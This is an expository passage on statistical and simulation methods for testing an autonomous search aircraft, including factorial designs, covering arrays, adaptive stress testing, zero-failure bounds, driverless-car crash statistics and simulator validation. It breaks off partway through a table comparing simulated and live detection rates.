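The statistician R. A. Fisher developed the theory of designed experiments at an English agricultural research station in the 1920s and 1930s. *Design of Experiments*, guidance from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), applies the theory to testing weapons. Planners choose a numerical measure of success, then list the factors likely to affect it and the levels each factor can take. For the search aircraft, the measure might be the share of flights on which it finds a hidden lorry, and the factors might include haze and the height of the sun.

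A factorial design includes every combination of the chosen levels. Suppose the team flies 80 searches, 20 in each combination of haze and sun, and gets these results:

| | High sun | Low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 20 of 20 (100%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Haze | 19 of 20 (95%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

Testing one factor at a time would leave out the last of these combinations and lead testers to expect a detection rate of about 90% there. The true rate is uncertain after only 20 flights, but its 95% interval, about 22% to 61%, is well below 90%.

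Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Haze lowers performance by 5 points under a high sun and 55 under a low one. The average drop, 30 points, is wrong for both. The National Academies' *Use of Experimental Design in Operational Testing*, a 1990s review by statisticians advising the Pentagon, also warns about averages. A 60% hit rate may mean 60% in every condition, or 100% in most conditions and zero in the rest.

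Even when the factors do not interact, a factorial design gets more information than one-at-a-time testing from the same number of trials. The National Academies' *A Short History of Experimental Design, with Commentary for Operational Testing* compares two ways to use 24 trials to study three factors with two levels each. In the one-at-a-time plan, testers run four trials at the baseline and four with one factor changed, and repeat this for each factor. If a single trial has variance σ², the estimated effect of each factor has variance σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2. In the factorial plan, they run all eight combinations of levels three times each, so every factor has twelve trials at each level and the variance falls to σ²/12 + σ²/12 = σ²/6.

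This threefold improvement somewhat overstates the factorial plan's advantage, because the one-at-a-time plan runs the same baseline twelve times in all. If testers pooled those twelve trials, the variance would be σ²/12 + σ²/4 = σ²/3, and the factorial plan would be only twice as good.

Here too, a random order of flights guards against gradual changes, such as a camera slowly losing focus. But the team cannot choose when haze occurs, so it can treat each day as a block and randomise the factors it does control, such as camouflage, within that day.

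Full factorial designs soon become too large. Twelve factors with only two levels each need 4,096 flights. A fractional factorial design uses a carefully chosen part of the full set, but it mixes up some effects. Suppose the team adds camouflage nets as a third factor, and the nets make no difference. A half-size design might include only four combinations: nets alone, haze alone, low sun alone, and all three together. With the detection rates in the table, flights with nets would average 70% and flights without them 95%. The team would blame the nets for a loss of 25 points that haze and low sun had caused together. Industrial experimenters mostly use these smaller designs to screen out unimportant factors before studying the rest more thoroughly.

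The 1990s review also looked at a real operational test of the US Army's Apache Longbow attack helicopter. The test included 30 mock battles, half of them with the previous version of the helicopter, and varied the type of mission and the time of day. It left out combinations that made no military sense, such as a deep attack in daylight. The reviewers approved of changing several factors together, but were less happy that operational tests concentrated on the most common conditions, which leaves little evidence about a system under severe stress.

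### Including every pair

The team can't fly every combination of twelve factors with four levels each, but it can test every pair of levels from different factors. There are 66 pairs of factors, each with 16 pairs of levels, for a total of 1,056 pairs of levels. A covering array is a list of trials that includes each of these at least once. Larger arrays include every triple, or every set of four.

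NIST, the US standards institute, illustrates the idea with four factors that have two levels each. If the factors are haze, low sun, nets and jamming, the team can fly once with none of them present, then four more times with three present, leaving out a different one each time. Those five flights cover every combination of levels for any two factors, while a full factorial design, which tests every combination of all four, would need sixteen.

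For the search aircraft's twelve factors, one flight includes 66 pairs of levels, so covering all 1,056 takes at least 16 flights. Sixteen would be enough only if no pair appeared twice. Lists without repeated pairs, called orthogonal arrays, exist for at most five factors when each has four levels. The mathematician Colbourn describes covering arrays as a relaxation of orthogonal arrays, since they allow repeats. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Östergård, Stevens and colleagues, 2019) studies the smallest possible sizes. Six factors with four levels need 19 trials, and seven need 21. Any list that covers twelve factors also covers seven of them, so the search aircraft needs at least 21 flights.

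Twenty-eight flights are enough. The team numbers each factor's levels from 1 to 4 and sorts the factors into groups of up to four. It then assigns each group one column of the 16-flight array for five factors, so that all the factors in a group share a level number on every flight. These flights cover every pair of levels for factors in different groups, but only the pairs with matching numbers for factors in the same group. Twelve more flights, in which the factors in a group always have different numbers, cover the remaining pairs. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) describes the two arrays used here, and *Mixed covering array construction by column expansion* combines arrays of this kind.

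The smallest possible list therefore has between 21 and 28 flights. Colbourn long maintained tables of the best known sizes, but they disappeared from his university's website in 2025 after he retired. Copies survive, and Grömping has been turning the constructions behind them into software that produces the arrays themselves. She notes in a talk on the project, *Covering Arrays for Practitioners*, that the ready-made arrays in NIST's library are sometimes much larger than the best known.

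The share of pairs that a set of trials includes is a simple measure of coverage. The 37 flights that change one factor at a time include 462 of the 1,056 pairs, or 44%. The 28 flights in the array include all of them. Choosing the levels at random for 28 flights would include about 84% on average, so a team that can't follow an exact list can still cover most pairs by varying its conditions at random.

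The number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, according to *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011), so adding factors requires few extra trials. Covering larger combinations of factors requires many more. If each factor has four levels, covering every set of three factors takes at least 64 flights, every set of four at least 256, and every set of six at least 4,096.

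Those larger sets may matter. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) cites analyses of failure reports in which most failures came from combinations of at most four to six inputs. But the smallest array can be hard to find. Mathematicians had known since 1993 that 17 trials could cover every triple for 16 two-level factors. To prove that a seventeenth factor requires an eighteenth trial, Hiess and Kampel ran a computation for almost 512 days.

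Software testers can often run a combination once and learn whether it works, but the search aircraft's results vary even under the same conditions. In haze under a low sun, it would find the lorry on 40% of flights, so one success there is little evidence that it can cope with that combination. If the team flew the whole array five times, the chance of five successes in that combination would be about 1%, provided the other factors made no difference. That would take 140 flights, or two weeks. After each failed flight, any of 66 pairs of levels could be the cause. To narrow these down, the team could start from the failed combination and change one factor at a time until the aircraft succeeded.

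Pair coverage is also only as good as the list of factors and levels. It counts a pair that occurs daily the same as one that occurs once in ten years, and it ignores values between the levels. Programmers also measure code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that a test runs. The Department of Defense warns that code coverage is little help in judging whether the tests of a whole autonomous system are adequate. It is especially uninformative for a trained detector, which may run the same instructions on a picture of a lorry as on one of a haystack.

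### A program that looks for failures

A covering array fixes every trial in advance. In a simulator, where trials are cheap, a program can use the result of each one to choose the next. Adaptive stress testing is a well-developed method of this kind. Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, designed it to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) gives the formal problem:

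maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ ∈ E

Here s is the state of the simulated world at each moment, a is what the environment does next, and E is the set of states that count as failures. For the search aircraft, the method would work as follows:

1. The team defines a failure, such as passing within 500 metres of a lorry in plain view without reporting it. It also estimates how likely each gust, patch of haze and camera error is.
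2. The search program, called the solver, chooses the disturbances for the next second of simulated flight.
3. The simulator applies them and lets the aircraft's own software respond. It then returns the probability of those disturbances and whether a failure has occurred.
4. A reward function converts this information into a score.
5. The solver and simulator repeat the process until the aircraft fails or time runs out. The solver then shifts its choices towards those that earned a higher total, and starts another flight.

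A typical reward function has three cases:

- during the flight, log p(a), where p(a) is the probability of the chosen disturbance
- at a failure, 0
- when time runs out without a failure, −α − βd, where α is a large penalty, β sets the weight of d, and d measures how far the aircraft was from failing

Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the solver can maximise the probability of a whole sequence by maximising the sum of its scores. Suppose a single gust with a probability of one in a million, which scores −13.8, makes the aircraft miss the lorry. Three ordinary gusts in a row, each with a probability of one in twenty, might have the same result. Their total score is −9.0, so the solver will choose them if the two flights are otherwise equally likely. Finding the ordinary gusts is also more useful, because the aircraft will meet them far more often.

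The solver needs no access to the internals of the aircraft's software, so the method also works on learned components. Lee and colleagues applied it to a prototype system that helps aircraft avoid each other, and looked for the most likely ways for two aircraft to come dangerously close. An extension looks for situations in which one system fails and another does not. The search aircraft's engineers could use it to look for situations where a new search policy is worse than the old one. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to driverless cars and compared two solvers, a tree search and one based on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from the rewards. The deep reinforcement learning solver found likelier failures, and found them more efficiently.

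The reward can also keep the solver from finding failures. If it subtracts points for every unlikely gust and failures are rare, the solver may learn to produce only calm weather. The distance d helps because it gives credit for near misses. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) likewise adds a hint at each step to the score for likelihood. But a good hint may be hard to construct. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian and found failures without using the distance between the two. It used an algorithm designed for problems in which rewards give little guidance, and this algorithm found failures in scenarios where other reinforcement learning methods could not.

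Some failures are also of little use. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, observed that the method tends to find accidents that no car could have avoided, and to find the same types repeatedly. For the search aircraft, this could mean a hundred versions of fog too thick for any camera to see through. When they built knowledge about driving into the search, it found a wider range of failures. Testers therefore still have to judge which failures are interesting, even when the search is automated.

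### Boundaries, opponents and random variation

Engineers may want to know where good performance ends as well as how the aircraft fails. Suppose that in haze the simulated detector finds a lorry with the sun 40 degrees above the horizon and misses it at 8 degrees. The program tries 24 degrees, halfway between, and keeps halving the interval in which the result changes. Five trials narrow the interval from 32 degrees to one. If results vary from flight to flight, the program has to repeat each trial and look for the sun angle at which the detection rate drops.

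The halving procedure assumes a single boundary. A detector that finds the lorry at 30 and 34 degrees but misses it at 32 has at least two more boundaries, which the procedure could easily miss. When there are many factors, a program can instead fit an approximate model to the results so far and add trials where the predicted outcome changes fastest. The Department of Defense recommends using such regions to choose the live flights. It adds that the search requires sufficiently representative simulations, since a boundary in a poor simulator may be far from the real one.

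Testing against an enemy calls for a different kind of search, because adaptive stress testing favours likely events, while the drivers who hide the lorries choose whatever works. A net painted to look like a hay bale might be a one-in-a-million sight over ordinary farmland, so a solver that penalised unlikely events would tend to avoid it. But once the drivers learn that the net fools the detector, they may put one on every lorry.

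In adversarial testing, people or programs play the enemy and look for weaknesses in the system. The Department of Defense advises testers to repeat these attacks as they learn more about the system, and to check whether its layers of defence still work under several kinds of attack. However, the testers' idea of the enemy may be wrong. For example, a team that knows a lot about jamming but little about camouflage will mostly find problems with jamming.

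In domain randomisation, a program generates thousands of simulated worlds with different light, weather, terrain, camera noise and limits on the aircraft's controls. This can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to look for, but it finds rare ones slowly. If a failure occurs in one out of every 100,000 worlds, 10,000 random worlds have less than a 10% chance of including it.

Choosing the ranges also requires expertise, because they must be wide enough to include difficult conditions without filling the tests with impossible ones. Developers use the same technique to train learned components. If testers use the developers' generator, they may test the detector on the same kinds of variation it was trained on and miss whatever the generator leaves out.

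### Why coverage is not a guarantee

In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues argue that no traditional statistical method can guarantee adequate coverage of an advanced autonomous system. Such a system has too many possible states, and its behaviour can change too sharply between them. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem because nobody knows how often the system will enter each state, even when it faces no enemy.

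They exempt simple machines, such as anti-lock brakes, whose decisions depend on a few measurements. For other systems, they think an efficient search for problem areas is essential but may not be enough. They also want testers to examine how the system reaches its decisions, and to combine what they find with other evidence in a written argument.

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook is more optimistic about statistical design. It calls adequate coverage the most important challenge that these methods can address. To make large problems manageable, it suggests that testers divide the range of conditions into regions, build approximate models of parts of a simulation, and revise the plan after each round. These steps don't answer Sparrow and colleagues' main objection, because better sampling still doesn't provide a guarantee. Designed experiments are still useful, though, because the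 80 flights in haze and sunlight would expose a serious fault, whatever else remained untested.

The search aircraft's 28-flight array includes every pair of levels on the team's list at least once. It does not guarantee coverage of a thirteenth factor that nobody listed, such as wet roads that shine like windscreens. Because the array treats each flight as a fixed set of conditions, it can also miss a failure that occurs only when the aircraft leaves thick cloud and immediately meets low sun.

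Searches for failures don't measure how often a system fails in ordinary use. If a solver makes the aircraft fail in 400 of 10,000 simulated flights, the 4% reflects how well the solver found failures. The aircraft might fail on one ordinary flight in 50, or one in 50,000. Finding no failures would be just as hard to interpret, since the solver might have tested the wrong situations.

Officials who read a test report can easily mistake poor results in rare conditions for the system's typical performance. The National Academies' reviewers suspected that this was one reason operational testers avoided extreme scenarios. A team can still test extreme cases if it reports them separately, says how it chose them, and keeps them out of the average.

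## How many trials a claim about rare failures needs

To measure how often the search aircraft fails in ordinary use, a team has to fly it in ordinary conditions and count the failures. Measuring common failures takes few flights. After 40 searches, the army could be fairly sure that the unit would find a hidden lorry more than half the time. But some failures are rare and serious, such as straying into another country's airspace. If the aircraft does that on one flight in 1,000, the army will probably not see it happen in 40 flights.

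### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the aircraft leaves its area on a fraction p of its flights. The chance that it stays inside on one flight is 1 − p, and the chance that it does so on n flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants to make enough flights that a clean record would be unlikely if the aircraft were bad. For 95% confidence, this means

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

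n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

When p is small, the answer is close to 3 ÷ p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Flights without a failure | Time at ten flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1 month |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 8 years |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million | 820 years |

Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were 1% or more, at most one in twenty tests of this length would end without a failure. This is different from a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, which also depends on how likely a rate that low was before anyone flew the aircraft.

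Even a good aircraft can easily spoil a clean record. One that strays on 0.1% of flights is ten times better than a 1% claim requires, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 flights. The team can decide beforehand to accept one failure. The aircraft then passes with either no failures or exactly one, so the condition becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

If the team accepts one failure, a 1% claim takes 473 flights, and the good aircraft's chance of passing rises from 74% to 92%. Accepting two failures takes 628 flights. The team has to choose how many failures to accept before it starts testing. If it restarted the count after each failure, even a bad aircraft would eventually pass by making 299 clean flights in a row.

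Testers can learn more from each flight by recording a measurement instead of a pass or fail. DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013) recommends, for example, recording the distance at which a submarine detects a mine, not just whether it did so beyond a set range. The search aircraft's team could record how close each flight came to the boundary. If the closest approach averaged 400 metres with a standard deviation of 100, a bell curve would predict about three crossings in 100,000 flights. But a hundred flights provide data only on the middle of the curve, and the curve doesn't account for a navigation bug that sends the aircraft two kilometres outside its area.

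### What the count assumes

The formula assumes independent trials, as does the interval for the army's 40 searches. In the worst case, all the flights on a given day succeed or fail together, so 299 flights over 30 days count as only 30 independent trials. They would then support a claim that the failure rate is below about 10%, instead of 1%.

The test flights also have to include the conditions of real use in their real proportions. Suppose an enemy jams satellite navigation on 5% of real flights, and the aircraft strays on a fifth of those. Its true failure rate is 1%. A team that never tests with jamming could complete 2,995 flights without a failure and claim a rate below 0.1%. A covering array doesn't meet this requirement, because it tests rare conditions as often as common ones.

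Finally, the aircraft must stay the same throughout the count, and somebody has to notice every failure.

### One failure in a billion hours

This arithmetic became a practical problem for engineers when computers began to fly airliners. Civil aviation rules required some critical systems to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and it was difficult to show that a system met this requirement. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered the requirement reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

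In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. A single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

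Butler and Finelli also considered testing faster than real time. If software received one input a month in service, and testers could check ten inputs a second, the expected test would last only 16 days. But flight control software already receives about ten or more inputs a second, so testers have no idle time to cut out. They also have to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

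Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other direction and asked what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the system, they derived a simple formula. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After a thousand hours without failure, there is therefore an even chance of a thousand more, and the chance of a billion more is about one in a million. The observer must see a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of another billion. The two researchers also considered other possible grounds for confidence, such as a good development process, mathematical proof and backup versions of the software, and concluded that even a combination of these would not justify the most demanding claims.

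*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) found the basic argument still valid. Littlewood and Strigini had not set a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available, though others had credited them with one. Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, which shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment and the oracle could be trusted. Some requirements had also become stricter. The designers of a proposed British nuclear reactor wanted a protection system that failed at most once in a billion demands, compared with a requirement of once in ten million for an earlier reactor, Sizewell B.

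### Driverless cars

Cars have a less demanding target than airliners, because human drivers crash fairly often. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, used American crash rates from 2013 to calculate how many miles driverless cars would need to drive to be compared with human drivers.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
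| Failure-free miles needed to rule out a higher rate | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles needed to estimate that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles needed to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row of mileages comes from the zero-failure bound. The mileages in the last row give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time of the study. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries.

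In a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, a software engineer called the estimate that testing would take centuries silly, since 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the estimate was for cars still awaiting permission to operate on a large scale. Assessing the past record of a fleet that already has permission is a different task.

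Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

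The benchmark covers people driving passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. Waymo counts every crash in which one of its cars hit something or was struck, whoever was at fault, unless its car was legally parked.

Chance is a poor explanation for differences this large. The last row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Even if the true average for that mileage were nine, less than a sixth of 58, a count as low as three would be unlikely.

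The comparison with human drivers leaves more room for doubt. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complained that driverless crash data are much harder to sort through than human data. One reason is that driverless companies must report even minor contact, while people never tell the police about many of their crashes. Waymo therefore adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and the reduction would still be 74%, rather than 82%.

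The benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers and old cars. Comparing against it shows what happens when Waymo's cars replace typical driving, but not how they compare with a sober person in a new car. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data for a crash-rate comparison with unimpaired drivers. Waymo also doesn't adjust for the time of day.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a similar pattern. Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, called the data promising but narrow. He reported that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, still wanted credible data on the causes and costs of claims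 before its members priced automated miles differently.

The results apply only to conditions like those in which Waymo's cars drove. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. None of the five areas gets much snow. Even within these limits, the benefit varies widely by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169.

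The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and at the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance. A test that allows up to two deaths would need about 580 million miles to show that the cars' death rate is below the human rate. The cars had covered less than half that distance by June 2026. If their true death rate is a fifth of the human rate, they would have an 87% chance of passing the test.

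### Making rare conditions common

Most developers of military aircraft will never log hundreds of millions of miles, so they look for methods that need fewer trials. In a simulator, a team can make dangerous conditions far more common than they really are, then correct for this in the results. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose a severe gust hits one real flight in 1,000, and one such gust in ten pushes the aircraft out of its area. The true failure rate is one in 10,000, so a thousand ordinary simulated flights would probably include no failures. The team instead puts a severe gust into half of the flights and gets 50 failures in a thousand. To turn this into a rate for real use, it calculates

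p̂ = (1 ÷ n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the conditions on flight i, and I is 1 if the aircraft failed and 0 otherwise. The probability of those conditions is f in real use and q in the simulator. Each flight with a gust has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.3 in 10,000. Ordinary simulation would need about 530,000 flights to be as precise.

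The method assumes that the team knows f. If severe gusts really hit one flight in 100, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, and the simulation would not reveal the mistake.

It also assumes that the failures happen in the conditions the team made common. The other 500 flights were in calm weather and had no failures, so the team can rule out only a calm-weather failure rate above about 0.6%, which is 60 times its estimate for the aircraft as a whole. A single failure in calm weather would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate from 1 to 21 in 10,000. If the simulator never produces some condition, such as glare from a lake, the tests cannot reveal failures in that condition. Programs that search for failures can help the team decide which conditions to make common, but the narrow interval around the estimate does not account for failures those programs miss.

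### Adding what the engineers already know

The zero-failure bound uses only the flight results. Testers have some reason to think an aircraft is safe before they fly it, and Bayesian inference can include that reason. It starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before the test, and updates those probabilities with the results.

The danger is an optimistic prior. A conservative approach asks the engineers for a single statement, for example that they are 90% sure the failure rate is no more than one in 10,000. The analyst then assumes the least favourable prior that fits this statement. If the team wants to claim a rate of no more than one in 1,000, the worst case places the whole 90% at exactly one in 10,000, and the other 10% just above one in 1,000, where a bad aircraft is hardest to distinguish from a good one. After n clean flights, the probability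 that the claim is true is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

with θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.001. This reaches 95% after 830 flights, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure bound. If the engineers were only 50% sure, they would need 3,270, so a weak prior saves nothing.

The saving is justified only if the engineers have good reason for the 90%. If they should have said 50%, then 830 clean flights support a probability of only 68%, though they will report 95%. A good track record could justify a strong prior. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer who starts with no opinion about a development method, then sees it succeed in all n attempts, should give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight successes would justify 90%. But the eight earlier aircraft would have to be similar to the new one, and somebody would have to have shown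 that each met the one-in-10,000 target. Littlewood and Strigini found little evidence of this kind for most software methods.

In his 2025 message, Strigini described his group's later work applying Bayesian reasoning to driverless cars. He wrote that confidence after a period of safe driving still depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand.

### Extrapolating from a falling failure rate

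Developers fix faults as they find them, so an aircraft late in its development should fail less often than its early versions did. The Department of Defense recommends plotting major failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time, and fitting a growth curve to predict when the system will be good enough. A common curve has the form

N(t) = a × tᵇ

where N is the total number of failures after a test time t, and a and b come from the data. If b is less than 1, failures are becoming rarer.

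In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total test time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 in the same units. A curve through these two points has b ≈ 0.48, which implies that making the system ten times more reliable would take about 84 times as much testing in total. Returns diminish because frequent faults appear first and engineers remove them first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing one improves the system less. In one set of large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

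Growth curves are useful for managing a project with a modest target, but they can't support claims about very rare failures. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth curve to each of six experimental programs and extended it to the aviation target. The last fault engineers would have to remove to reach that target would take 45,000 to 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

Extrapolation also assumes that later conditions will resemble earlier ones, and the Department of Defense warns that most models do not account for changes in the environment. Suppose the search aircraft leaves its area on one flight in 20 in May and one in 200 in August. Extrapolating that improvement gives a rate of one in 2,000 by November, but summer flights provide little evidence of how the aircraft will perform in autumn gales. The rate may also have fallen because the team kept repeating the routes on which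 earlier versions had failed. In that case, the improvement mostly reflects how well the engineers learned those routes.

### After a software update

Most growth models also assume that every repair works, or that the occasional bad one averages out. Littlewood and Strigini thought these assumptions unacceptable for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. To be confident that the repaired program is at least as reliable as the old one, its developers need to know that the repair introduced no new fault. The only way the two researchers saw to establish this was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Retraining a vehicle detector makes this harder still, because it can change the detector's response to any picture, including those the old version handled well.

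Strictly, failure-free hours count only for the software version in use at the time. Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven by a succession of software releases, not just the current one, so they are good evidence about how the company produces and checks releases but weaker evidence about the newest one. Waymo decides whether each release is ready through a separate safety review, then uses the crash record to check that the review is working.

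If the search aircraft has made 2,995 flights without a failure when the engineers load an update, its record supports a failure rate below 0.1% for the old version. After 100 flights without a failure, the new version's own record supports only a rate below 3%. How much of the old record still applies depends on what the update changed. If none of it does, and the engineers update the software every two weeks, each version makes only 140 flights. No version's record can then support a failure rate below about 2%, however many years the programme lasts.

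## Simulations and stand-in vehicles as sources of evidence

Engineers who update the search aircraft every two weeks could put each new version through thousands of simulated flights overnight. The results apply to the real aircraft only to the extent that the simulated one behaves like it. Test teams therefore combine simulation with a series of increasingly realistic trials, and check the results of each stage against those of the next.

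### Live, virtual and constructive tests

Military testers classify trials by which parts are real. In a live test, real people operate real equipment in a real place. In a virtual test, real people operate simulated equipment. For example, a supervisor at a control station might oversee an aircraft that exists only in software. In a constructive test, a computer simulates the people too, and can often run a whole search in much less time than a real one would take.

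One test event can combine live, virtual and constructive parts. Suppose the army wants to know how three search aircraft would divide up an area containing forty lorries, but it has only one aircraft and three lorries. It can fly the real aircraft over the range (live), have a soldier at a desk supervise a simulated second one (virtual), and have a computer simulate the third aircraft and the other lorries (constructive). This is a good way to test whether the aircraft coordinate their routes, but a poor way to test the vehicle detector unless engineers can insert the simulated lorries into the live camera picture with the right shadows and haze. The Department of Defense advises testers to begin with mostly constructive parts and add virtual and live ones as the system matures.

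### From a desktop computer to the real aircraft

A typical programme for the search aircraft would have six stages.

| Stage | What is real | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Decision software | Thousands of cheap flights, which expose gross errors | Detailed aerodynamics and camera effects |
| Detailed simulation | Decision software | Interactions between parts, such as a steep turn that swings the camera | Whatever the modellers got wrong or never thought of |
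| Processor in the loop | Software and onboard computer | Whether decisions arrive in time | Real sensors and controls |
| Hardware in the loop | The same, plus some sensors and control motors on a bench | Electrical noise, delays and wiring faults | Moving air and real scenery |
| Surrogate | Software on a different aircraft | Real gusts, light and radio conditions | The final aircraft's handling and camera position |
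| Final aircraft | The whole system | How the finished parts work together | Conditions that the test range cannot provide |

"In the loop" means that the software's decisions affect what happens next. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, point out that spacecraft testers often feed recorded data to the flight computer instead. That checks whether the software runs, but not where its decisions lead. If the search aircraft's planner orders a turn to the east, a recording of a westward flight will keep showing the west. A simulator in the loop calculates where the turn takes the aircraft and produces the next picture from there. It also shows the effect of delays, since an aircraft flying at 50 metres a second covers 25 metres while a slow computer spends half a second on one picture.

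Timing also limits how much testers can speed up a simulation. The Department of Defense warns that decision software designed to run in real time may behave unrealistically when it runs faster. The department wants testers to use the same software that will fly, where practical, in a government-owned simulator that the developer does not control. The buyer may have to negotiate access to that software in the contract.

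A surrogate is a stand-in vehicle that carries the autonomy software before the real vehicle does. The department describes a progression from simulated physics to small, cheap drones and then to a modified fighter, and notes that even a foam hobby aircraft can supply useful flight data. Crashing a surrogate costs less than crashing the real vehicle, and because testers already know how a mature surrogate handles, they can more easily tell a software fault from an airframe fault.

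How well results from a stand-in aircraft apply to the real one depends on the behaviour being tested. The radius of a level turn is v² ÷ (g × tan φ), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At a bank of 30 degrees, a foam aircraft flying at 15 metres a second has a turn radius of about 40 metres, while the search aircraft, at 50 metres a second, has one of about 440 metres. The foam aircraft might therefore keep a possible lorry in view throughout while circling it, but the search aircraft might lose sight of it under the same policy. Results from a test of whether the software obeys the boundary on the map would apply better, provided the engineers allowed for the wider turns.

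### Checking a simulator against real flights

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) includes a nine-step process from the Institute for Defense Analyses. The team first writes down the simulator's intended use. It chooses the quantities to compare and the factors likely to affect them, decides how large a difference it can accept, and estimates how much data it needs. It then alternates between running the model, testing the real system and improving the model. Finally, it verifies that the program implements the intended model, compares the results with live data and decides whether the simulator is good enough for its stated use.

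Some outcomes vary too much to compare usefully between simulation and reality. The Department of Defense advises against using overall mission success as the measure, and prefers specific measures that strongly affect it, such as the range at which an aircraft is detected. For the search aircraft, the team chooses the share of flights on which the detector finds a hidden lorry. The team decides in advance that the simulated share must be within 10 percentage points of the real one.

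The team makes 40 live flights in clear weather and 40 in haze. For each flight, it records the wind, the height of the sun and the position of the lorry, then simulates the flight 250 times under the same conditions.

| Weather | Simulated rate | Live result | 95% interval for the live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 91% | 36 of 40 (90%) | 77% to 96% |
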